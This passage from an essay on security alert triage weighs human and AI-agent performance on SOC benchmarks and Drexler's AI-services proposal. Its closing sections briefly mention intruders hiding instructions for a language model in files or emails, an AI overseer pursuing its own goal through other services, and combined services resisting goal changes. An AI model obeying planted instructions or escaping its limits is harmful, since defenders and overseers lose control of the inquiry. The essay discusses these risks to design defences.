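| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| Escalated alarms that were real, mean | 80% | 42% |
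| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision, the share of escalated alarms that are real, fell from 80% to 33%. The change in base rate alone could explain nearly all of this drop, which Layman and Roden took as a loss of accuracy. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, she escalates 20 real alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 80%. With 7 real and 43 false, she escalates 5.6 real alarms and 8.6 false ones on average, and her precision drops to 39%, even though she judges each alarm as well as before. Both groups also made about the same share of correct decisions overall.

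The difference in time is better evidence of a real effect. The group with more false alarms averaged 21.4 seconds per alarm, while the other group averaged 15.6. Layman and Roden suggested that the slower group may have seen too few real alarms to learn what one looked like. If alerts that normally take ten minutes were slowed by the same proportion, Capita's lone analyst would get through about 105 a day instead of 144.

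The breaches depended mostly on missed attacks, and the experiment found no statistically significant difference in how often volunteers missed attacks. But the second group's mean score was nine points lower, and the group saw only seven real alarms, so one mistake lowered a volunteer's score by 14 points. The experiment could easily have been too small to detect a moderate increase in missed attacks.

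One volunteer in this group reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Doing so had no downside for the volunteer, whereas Ernest Tan at SingHealth expected an escalation to bring him sleepless days and nights.

### When attacks are very rare

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 messages). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount.

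Psychologists call this decline in people's ability to recognise rare signals the prevalence effect. It differs from the base-rate problem, in which the analyst's skill stays the same and only the mix of alerts changes. Layman and Roden suggested that the effect may appear only when real alarms are very rare, which would explain why they did not find it when 14% of alarms were real. The two tasks also differed in many other ways, so other explanations are possible.

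Sawyer and Hancock described a "prevalence paradox" that follows from better filtering. Suppose 200 of 10,000 emails are attacks and people catch 80% of them, missing 40. A new filter removes 180 attacks, and because the remaining 20 are so rare, people now catch only 60% of them and miss 8. The filter still prevents most of the harm, but twice as many attacks get through as the 4 a manager would have predicted from the old 80%.

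The prevalence effect could help explain the two dismissals at Homeland Security and how Target's analysts judged an alert that looked like many harmless ones. It does not fit SingHealth in June 2018, where the administrators found the activity suspicious, or Capita, where the main problem was delay.

Layman and Roden cite some earlier experiments in which operators who lacked the information to check an alarm tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. Target's analysts were in a similar position if they saw only the label "malware.binary". Layman and Roden also cite a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. The university analysts used this kind of knowledge when they recognised their students' Cloudflare tunnels.

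### An hour in a laboratory and months on shift

Volunteers in a laboratory know they are being tested, which probably makes them more alert than an analyst on a quiet night shift. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, an experiment on recognising phishing emails, acknowledges this problem. The researchers told participants the aim beforehand and set no time limit. They also made half of the emails phishing, because a realistic share would have required far more emails.

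A one-hour test cannot show how months on shift change an analyst. An analyst who has correctly dismissed the same alert 500 times has a strong reason to dismiss it again, which makes her more likely to miss an attack that resembles a routine alert. But she has also learned which machines run the backups, which makes her better at recognising unusual activity. Layman and Roden's volunteers became faster during the session, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to learning or fatigue.

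The alarms in that experiment were also unrelated to each other, and volunteers could find everything they needed to judge each one on a single screen or in the playbook. At Neiman Marcus, the alerts kept coming back, which was itself a clue. Short experiments are therefore better evidence about how people judge a single alert than about how they connect several.

### AI systems and the single alert

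Researchers now test language models on similar work, such as classifying a single alert as an attack or a harmless event, or reconstructing an attack from scattered records. A model may do one of these tasks well and the other badly.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, covers neither task directly. It gives a model a report on what a piece of malware did in a sealed test environment, or a published report on an attacker, and asks multiple-choice questions about it. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that one score gives credit only for choosing exactly the correct options, while a second gives partial credit for overlap. If A and C are correct and the model chooses A, C and D, it scores 0 on the first and 2/3 on the second. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises this format because the model does not have to find the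 evidence in raw records.

ALERT-BENCH is much closer to an analyst's job. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built it from four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. The AI system receives one alert, searches the surrounding records freely, and then escalates or dismisses the alert with a justification. Of the test's 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to the attack.

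In one example, an alert fires when the user rebecca.blake logs in to the mail server from an address inside the company. Its severity is 3 out of 15. A search finds seven successful logins from that address in three minutes, which could come from an attacker's script or from a mail program that keeps reconnecting. There are no failed logins and no logins from outside the company. The correct answer is to dismiss the alert, but the AI agent investigating it initially proposed escalating it, with a stated confidence of 95%.

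The researchers compare each decision with a hidden label. They report both the share of attack alerts the system dismissed and the share of all alerts it sent to people, because a system that dismissed everything would create no work for people but miss every attack.

The first test compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts with the best method and 70.2% with the worst. These figures are for an old model, but its search records show a mistake that people also make.

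The systems often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. With one of the five methods, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, and 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five, the systems dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those dismissals (18.4%) were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing alerts at random. 3CX made a similar mistake when it relied on a clean VirusTotal scan, which new malware would probably have passed.

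Asking the model to review its own decisions usually made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

### Requiring more evidence to dismiss

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has found evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough to justify doing so. With the same GPT-4.1 model, it dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to people. It made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

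The second and third agents seem to have contributed little to catching attacks. They correctly overturned the first agent's proposal 31 times, but all 31 cases were harmless alerts that the first agent had proposed escalating. In a smaller trial with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full system each caught 50, though the full system raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that the gain came mainly from a better first investigation.

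AIDA's result probably overstates how well it would do on a more difficult attack, because the sample contained few attacks that looked like everyday activity. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed 7 and raised about 12. Nobody would have known to do this in advance, and AIDA did not do it. AIDA missed all three alerts from one kind of scan and one of the two alerts in which the intruder gained administrator rights.

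A second, more varied scenario had 20 attack alerts among 337. AIDA caught 19. For the other one, it searched for a web address that appeared only once, found nothing except the original alert, and dismissed it. All three agents agreed, based on that incomplete evidence.

### Verdicts compared with those of a real SOC

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at CrowdStrike (2026) compared AI verdicts with the decisions of working analysts. They used detections from Windows computers that people in a large SOC had labelled malicious or benign. They trained a model on eight weeks of data, set its confidence thresholds on the next two weeks, and tested it on 42,686 detections from the week after that. Its verdicts matched the human labels 82.6% of the time.

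The analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed detections were benign. The researchers set the threshold to meet that target, but in the test week, after a gap of no more than a few weeks, only 90.8% were benign by the human labels, so about one closure in eleven was wrong. A simpler version of the system stayed above 98%, but it closed only 22% of the benign detections, compared with 65% for the full version. The researchers concluded that such a system would need continued monitoring and regular recalibration.

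The 90.8% also depends on the mix of detections. The published scores for a sample of 1,000 imply that about 61% were malicious, far more than in most alert queues. If the whole test week had the same mix, the system would have automatically closed about 4% of the malicious detections. If it had the same error rates in a queue where attacks were rare, nearly all of its closures would be correct, but it would still close about 4% of the attacks. So the share of attacks closed is a much better measure of safety than the share of closures that are correct.

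General-purpose models did worse on this task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified only 47% of the malicious detections, though it was right about 96% of those it classified as malicious. It had not been trained on this SOC's labels and could not search for more evidence. Newer models have been released since.

All of these figures measure agreement with analysts. If an analyst wrongly dismissed an attack, the label is "benign" and the model is scored as correct for repeating the mistake. The test also used stored data, so it does not measure what happens when people rely on the model's verdicts.

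### Reconstructing an attack from scattered records

Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench* tests whether an AI agent can follow an attack through a company's logs. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, against a fictional company called Alpine Ski House. For each attack, they built a graph connecting every alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentions. A language model then wrote questions that start at one alert and end at a detail connected to another. The agent has to find the connection by querying up to 57 tables of logs.

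In one question, the starting clue is a login from an anonymous internet address, 170.54.121.63, at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, and the answer is the security identifier of the account involved in a suspicious email rule. Intruders use such rules to hide or forward a victim's messages. The reference solution is to find the user who logged in, then look up that user's identifier.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took 16 steps. It guessed a column name wrongly, then searched the exact second and found nothing. When it widened the search to the whole day, it found the user, then followed two email logs to an alert that listed the right identifier. Its answer was correct, but that alert concerned a malicious link, so the agent had not connected the account to the email rule.

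A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it contains the second-to-last step of the solution, 0.16 if it contains the step before that, and so on. An agent that submitted only the user's ID here would score 0.4. Another model marks the answers, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 163 results by hand.

GPT-4o averaged 0.293 on the 589 test questions. Claude Opus 4.5, released more than a year ago in November 2025, has the highest published score, 0.606. Later results on the same data are hard to compare with these scores. *CT0* (2026), for example, uses only 84 test questions, allows six queries for each and requires an exact match. CTI-REALM, a follow-up from Microsoft, instead tests how well agents write detection rules.

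Results for newer models come from another test. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave them 31 questions from a public contest about two attacks on a fictional company. Most questions came with the answers to earlier ones, and a wrong answer brought a hint at the cost of some points. The contest data had been public since 2017, so the researchers also ran the models without access to the logs:

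| Model | Question only | No logs, but earlier answers supplied | With the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |

Opus 4.8 and Sol could earn half the points without access to any evidence, probably because the contest's answers were in their training data. Fable 5's result is more convincing, since it scored very little without the logs and 88.4% with them. Scores also varied between runs. Sol's fell to 78.8% in a later run after a change to the researchers' account, though the researchers could not establish the cause. Still, by mid-2026 the best models could answer most questions about a known attack if someone told them what to look for.

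They did far worse without that guidance. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw log records at a time and asked them to find the malicious events, with no questions or hints. The best model, Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. This measure is harsh, because a defender can discover an intruder from a single event, and Opus 4.6 is older than the models in the table. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the job is much easier for someone who knows there was an attack and which part of it to ask about, which the staff in the real cases did not know.

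Agents also lose evidence when they write up their findings. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on reconstructed attacks by skilled, persistent intruders. On average, the agents found enough evidence to support 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could reveal, but the evidence they formally cited supported only 25.0%. A person who took over from such an agent would miss much of what it had found, just as the senior analyst at the hotel chain never learned that the malware had almost the same name as the backup software.

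### A test of the harmless explanation

None of these tests measures the mistake made at 3CX and Homeland Security, where people accepted a harmless explanation too early. ALERT-BENCH comes closest, because the systems it tested closed attack alerts after searches that proved nothing, but it does not vary whether a convincing innocent explanation is available. The questions in ExCyTIn-Bench and the public contest concern attacks already known to have happened, so the agent never has to decide whether an attack occurred.

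A suitable test would use the same alert with and without an explanation, in cases where the explanation is true and cases where it is false. Take the hotel chain's alert about a program packing files on server X. In half of the cases an intruder is behind it, and in the other half it really is the backup software. Some participants also see a note from the IT department: "We changed the backup software last night." The logs contain enough to tell the cases apart, such as the account that started the program, but only if the participant looks. The results might come out like this (the figures are invented):

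| Share of alerts dismissed | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 10% | 40% |
| Backup software | 60% | 90% |

Here the note raises dismissals by 30 percentage points whether it is true or not, so people are accepting it without checking. If they checked it properly, dismissals of the real backup would rise to 90% while dismissals of the intruder stayed at 10%. The researchers could then vary the source of the explanation. A colleague's earlier verdict might persuade people more than a familiar file name, which would help explain the second dismissal at Homeland Security.

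The test would also have to continue after the first decision. At 3CX, the clearest evidence appeared a week after the first alert, and at Capita a second detection came more than a day after the first. Researchers could show participants such evidence after they first decide and measure how long they take to reopen the case, including when they have already created an exception for the program.

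Attacks should also be rare in the test, which means people would need a lot of time to complete it. Including 30 attacks at a rate of 1% would take 3,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, which ten analysts could do in 50 hours apiece. Recruiting ten is possible, since Kersten, Mulders and colleagues ran an experiment with that many first-line analysts in a commercial SOC. Ideally, the analysts would consent to the test and receive its alerts during normal shifts, without knowing which ones belonged to it. Escalating an alert would then involve the same work and potential embarrassment as usual.

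Testing an AI system on the same 3,000 alerts would cost about $330, at the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues paid. Even a test with one attack in every 10,000 alerts would cost only about $33,000. The cases would have to be new, because a model that had seen the answers in training could recognise the intruder without checking the explanation.

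## Whether dividing the work causes the failure

In most controlled tests, a person or an AI system judges a single alert. In several of the breaches, the evidence was spread across many alerts that different people handled. Dividing the work this way could cause a failure even if each person judged their own alert correctly.

### Four weak signs

Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and an intruder is using one of them on a typical day. The odds that a given server is under attack are then about 1 to 10,000. Security software looks for four signs, such as a login at an odd hour or an unfamiliar program. Each sign appears on 80% of the servers under attack and on 4% of the others, so it is 20 times likelier under attack. By Bayes' theorem, each sign that appears multiplies the odds by 20:

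| Signs on the same server | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| One | 20 to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Two | 400 to 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Three | 8,000 to 10,000 | 44% |
| Four | 160,000 to 10,000 | 94% |

Suppose each sign goes to a different analyst, who judges it alone and closes it. Each analyst sees a 0.2% chance of an attack and will be right to dismiss the alert about 499 times in 500, even though the four signs together would put the chance at 94%. Training the analysts to judge single alerts better would not help, because they already judge them correctly.

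However, one person doesn't have to do the whole calculation. If the first analyst passes on odds of "20 to 10,000" instead of closing the alert, and each of the next three multiplies the odds by 20, the fourth will arrive at a probability of 94%. Evidence is lost only when someone closes an alert or passes on less than they knew, as the night analyst at the hotel chain did when she left her doubt about the file name out of the ticket.

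### When the signs share a cause

Multiplying the odds is valid only if seeing one sign doesn't change the chance of seeing another, both among servers under attack and among those that aren't. Real alerts often don't meet this condition because one harmless event can set off several of them.

For example, suppose maintenance jobs run on 2% of the harmless servers each day, and each job produces all four signs. Other harmless causes bring the total for each sign back to 4%, so each sign alone is still 20 times likelier under attack. But all four appear together on about 2% of harmless servers, compared with 41% of those under attack, again a ratio of about 20. Seeing all four signs therefore raises the probability of an attack only to 0.2%, no higher than seeing one.

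It would then be very useful to ask whether there was any maintenance on the server. If there was none, the probability of an attack rises above 99%, because the four signs almost never coincide by accident without maintenance. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but asking about a shared cause can often be more informative than another alert.

Passing on only a number is also risky when signs share a cause. Unless the next analyst knows which signs produced the number, she may count the same evidence twice.

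The analyst also needs a reason to combine the signs. On a typical day, each sign appears on about 400 harmless servers. If she can combine a login on one server with a program on another, she can always find four signs and make up an attack to fit them. If the signs are independent and must all be on the same server, all four appear together by chance only about once in 39 days. A shared account or a connection between two machines can also justify linking alerts, provided an attack would explain the link better than chance.

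### Pearl Harbor and the space shuttle

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied a similar problem in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises the book as saying that the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States because Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. Signals are evidence of the coming attack, and noise is the mass of incomplete and conflicting information around that evidence.

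The United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier warnings had not been followed by attacks, which made the United States less vigilant. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

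Dividing the work explains only part of this. An analyst who had all the intelligence would also have had the reports about Siberia and Panama. Even an analyst who combines the evidence well can reject the right conclusion if she starts out thinking it very unlikely. In the example of the four signs, an analyst who starts with odds of 1 to 10 million instead of 1 to 10,000 reaches only 1.6% after seeing all four. The economist Thomas Schelling makes a similar point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, in a passage reproduced by the bookseller Powell's. He thought misreading signals was less of a danger than "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar dangers.

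Combining evidence also takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical treatment of Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who can warn a decision maker now or wait until she knows more. Her choice depends on how the signals are related and how quickly the crisis develops. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time policies" for computer security. In the example, a third sign raises the probability from 3.8% to 44%, but the intruder may finish before it appears.

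The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a theory that deals much more directly with how organisations divide knowledge. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which launched at 36°F in January 1986 and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold could weaken the rubber O-rings sealing the booster segments, and had advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

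Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for erosion. Each time, engineers examined the damage, calculated a safety margin and accepted it. A flight with little or no damage often followed, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Once erosion became frequent, it looked routine. The engineers reported to their superiors that the risk was acceptable, and four levels of review relied on their analysis and approved that conclusion.

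Something similar happens when an analyst closes a ticket as benign and later readers see only the verdict. But a summary such as PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), which emphasises knowledge scattered among silos, could suggest that sharing information more widely would have prevented the failure. The engineers who had the data had themselves come to see the damage as normal, so sharing their verdict would have spread the mistake.

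NASA's later experience supports this. After Challenger, it began recording all anomalies so that it could track problems over time. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck the wing during launch. Videos of the strike circulated widely within NASA, and there were 16 days before re-entry. But NASA had treated foam damage as a maintenance problem since the first shuttle flight in 1981, so a record of earlier strikes could easily have looked reassuring. NASA blocked engineers' attempts to get satellite images of the shuttle because the engineers had not followed the proper procedure. Vaughan writes that managers expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe.

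Nobody was trying to deceive NASA, whereas an intruder can give a program the name of the company's backup software. The comparison is therefore of little help in recognising an attack. It is stronger evidence about records, because a record of past verdicts can preserve a mistake as easily as a person can.

### Giving the whole case to one person

A single investigator could follow each suspected attack from the first alert to containment. This would remove the handoffs within a case, but it would not reduce the number of alerts. The company in the base-rate example had about 1,010 alerts a day, which make 509,545 possible pairs, too many for anyone to compare. An investigator who spends four hours on each case can finish only two in a shift. The company would therefore need many investigators, each with some of the alerts, and the alerts from one attack could still be split between them.

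A lone investigator can also reach the wrong conclusion. If she decides early that the program on the hotel chain's server X is backup software, the large archive and the nightly schedule will both seem to confirm it. The Irish health service's staff received Hospital A's warning and reports from their own supplier within a day of each other, yet concluded that the hospital was the source of the threat. In such cases, a colleague who examines the evidence before hearing the explanation may help more than a smoother handoff.

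Organisations that investigated successfully also divided the work. FireEye had more than 100 people working on its intrusion, Hospital A brought in an outside firm, and the State Department had to pass its suspicion to Microsoft. Capita often had only one analyst on duty, yet its alert waited 58 hours. So dividing the work doesn't always lead to failure, and failure can happen without it. Dividing it creates places where evidence can get lost, but organisations differ greatly in how much they lose.

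### Drexler's case for combining services

The same issue arises in a debate about how to build advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a collection of AI services and objected to the common assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing broad goals. Each service would perform a particular task with limited time and resources, and some would coordinate others. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services.

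Drexler pointed out that by dividing labour, organisations already achieve more than any individual can. A company that makes chemicals needs chemists, engineers and financial managers, but each can learn and do most of their job without knowing what the others know. The people who coordinate them need only some of what each specialist knows. A single system that did all this work would need the same divisions internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

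He gave an example from machine translation. In one system, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks developed specialities during training that nobody had assigned.

Drexler also saw a safety advantage in separate services, because independent systems can check each other's proposals. One service could look for a harmless explanation of an alert while another tried to refute it. This would help catch wrong explanations only if the two services were independent. Two copies of the same model reading the same incomplete record might well make the same mistake.

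An intrusion is a harder case for Drexler's argument than his example of a chemical company. The intruder chooses a route, which may run from a contractor's password to a payment terminal and then to a file server, and has a reason to leave as little evidence as possible in any one place. The most important evidence may be the connection between two specialists' work. This does not refute Drexler's model, which includes a coordinating service, but much more depends on the coordinator here than in the chemical company.

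The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more general form of this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it constantly, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. An investigator has to revise their idea of what an intruder wants in a similar way, since each new fact can change the meaning of earlier ones.

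Later developments make one part of the dispute less important. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Its author had read the report as describing a separate model trained from scratch for each job, though Drexler may not have intended this. In a later proposal, Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", because the same highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles. A triage service could then draw on as much knowledge of attackers as the investigator does. It could still miss the attack if it received only one alert, so the record it receives may matter more than its training.

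### A shared record, an estimate and a question

The breaches can be interpreted as cases where the defenders lacked a few specific services, each of which could have narrow limits, or as cases where they lacked someone who would keep asking what the intruder wanted. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar choice in AI design, between services that plan, forecast or verify within a process people control and agents that combine perception, memory and action, and learn for themselves when to act or seek more information.

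The narrow services would share a case record that keeps each alert, including closed alerts, with the machine, account and evidence behind it. One service would regularly recalculate the chance of an attack from all the alerts about the same machine or account. When the estimate passed a set level, a rule would trigger a question to someone who could confirm or rule out the harmless explanation.

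The example with four signs gives a rough idea of the workload. Asking about every server with at least one sign would mean about 1,500 questions a day. Requiring any two signs would produce about 91 false alarms a day and still catch 97% of the attacks. At five minutes each, those 91 questions would take one person most of a shift. About 1 in 95 of the flagged servers (roughly 1%) would be under attack. This is lower than the 3.8% for two particular signs because any two of the four signs can appear together by accident.

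Axelsson argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detector, and combining signs is one way to reduce them without improving any single detector. It reduces them less if the signs share a cause. In the maintenance example, the jobs alone would trigger the rule about 200 times a day, so the rule would have to check the maintenance schedule before alerting anyone.

These services would address several of the failures directly. At Capita, the second detection on the same laptop would have raised the estimate even though the priority label stayed the same. At Homeland Security, the reviewer would have received the second alert together with the first, which someone had already dismissed. At SingHealth, an automatic question could have helped because nobody would have had to risk embarrassment by deciding to send it.

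The SolarWinds case is less encouraging. According to the SEC, the company's staff linked the two customers' reports but still gave both incidents the lowest rating. An automatic estimate might have been harder to dismiss, but staff would still have had to find the foreign code in their product.

None of these services would need to pursue a goal of its own, though the estimating service would need detailed knowledge of what intruders want. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) explains that Drexler's distinction is about a system's goals rather than its knowledge. Software is more like an agent when its goals cover many domains and long periods. A service can therefore infer that someone is probably collecting card numbers, report this, and stop.

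### The investigation after FireEye's question

FireEye's first question was whether the employee had registered the second phone. The narrow services are very well suited to asking this, because a rule could send the question for every new phone without estimating the intruder's purpose.

The next steps would also have been fairly easy to write down in advance. Once the employee denied registering the phone, someone had to find out where his account had logged in and which machines it had reached. Capita's written procedure called for a similar search.

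The weeks that followed better support the case for a persistent investigator. FireEye's staff turned to the SolarWinds server only after nearly every other lead had failed. A written procedure could have required them to check every trusted program on the network, but it could hardly have specified which to take apart first. They had to choose each new inquiry based on which earlier ones had failed.

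Services could still divide this work. One could read the record and propose the three most informative inquiries, another could carry them out, and a third could check the results for mistakes. Each would stop after its task, but the investigation would continue under a rule that no one may close a confirmed intrusion until someone has recorded how the intruder got in. Under that rule, Palo Alto Networks would have kept its case open after blocking the download, because it had not explained why a SolarWinds server was trying to fetch an attack tool.

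The rule would have to apply only to confirmed intrusions. Researchers could not explain almost a quarter of the recent alerts at the supercomputing centre in Illinois, and an organisation that kept every unexplained alert open would soon have millions. Even then, an intruder may have deleted the evidence, so someone would need the authority to stop a hopeless search and record the question as unanswered.

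It is debatable whether such a combination would still count as a set of bounded services. Ngo argued that an overseer that combined services would need a broad understanding of the world and might need to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also pursued a goal, it could use the other services to achieve it. He expected Drexler to answer that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree mainly about whether that arrangement could compete with a unified system.

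An investigation has a narrower goal than the goal of the overseer Ngo had in mind. Finding out how an intruder got in can take weeks and involve many parts of a company, but it ends with an answer. By the standard in *Agenty AGI How Tempting*, a system given this task is more like an agent than one asked a single question, but much less like an agent than one told to keep the company safe indefinitely.

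Dividing the work among services doesn't guarantee that the combined system will stay within its intended goal. Drexler himself said that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in combined services needed more study. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, his later proposal, objected that systems with many parts can also resist changes to their goals, citing corporations and totalitarian regimes. In security, services rewarded for closing cases quickly could together make it very hard to reopen one, even if none of them had that aim.

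FireEye's experience doesn't show whether services could have replaced its investigators. Their work was divided, but each investigator could notice something odd and pursue it without a rule. The public accounts don't describe how they chose their leads or how many ideas they rejected. The case therefore shows that persistence was valuable, but it is weak evidence that persistence has to come from one mind or one agent.

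### Inquiry without the power to act

An investigator who keeps asking questions doesn't need the power to act on the answers. Persistence and power are separate choices in designing a system:

| | Cannot change other systems | Can change other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after one task | A service that asks whether an employee registered a phone | Software that deletes malware |
| Continues until it has an explanation | An investigator who reads logs and asks questions | An investigator who can also disconnect machines and disable accounts |

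At Neiman Marcus, the daily deletion went on without any continuing investigation, and the thieves kept stealing cards. Volexity, by contrast, could keep investigating the think tank's server, but it had no access to SolarWinds' source code and could not withdraw the update.

An AI investigator could work with similar limits. *Role Architectures* proposes using language models in specific roles, each with designated inputs and actions. An investigator's role might let it read copies of logs, run a suspicious file in a sealed environment and send questions to named people, but not delete anything, disconnect a server or change its own permissions.

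The system should probably not be able to close a case alone either. Even with no power over any server, it can do serious harm if closing a case stops other people from looking. At Homeland Security, two dismissals left the intruders free to continue.

Reading and asking questions carry their own risks. An intruder who took over the investigator would gain its access to every log and mailbox, and a question sent to a compromised account could warn the intruder. Intruders also write some of the file names and emails the investigator has to read, and could hide instructions for a language model in them. Tight limits on the investigator's actions would reduce the damage from such instructions but would not stop them from misleading the inquiry.

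Separating inquiry from action also creates a new handoff between the investigator and whoever can cut off the intruder. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions is useful here. He expected competition to favour AI control where speed is critical, as in missile defence, but thought people could keep control of strategic decisions by choosing among options that AI systems prepare. Isolating one laptop for an hour is close to a tactical decision because it is urgent and easy to reverse. Disconnecting Ireland's national health network would affect patients across the country, so a person should decide, preferably with the options and their likely effects already worked out.

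Ngo doubted that people would stay involved for long if they could no longer improve on the AI's advice, because removing them would be more efficient. Security teams already face that pressure because an intruder can move faster than a person can approve each step. But a team that keeps the investigator from acting must make sure someone else acts quickly. An investigator that had understood the threat at Capita by noon on 22 March 2023 would have had 21 minutes to find a person who could take the laptop off the network.
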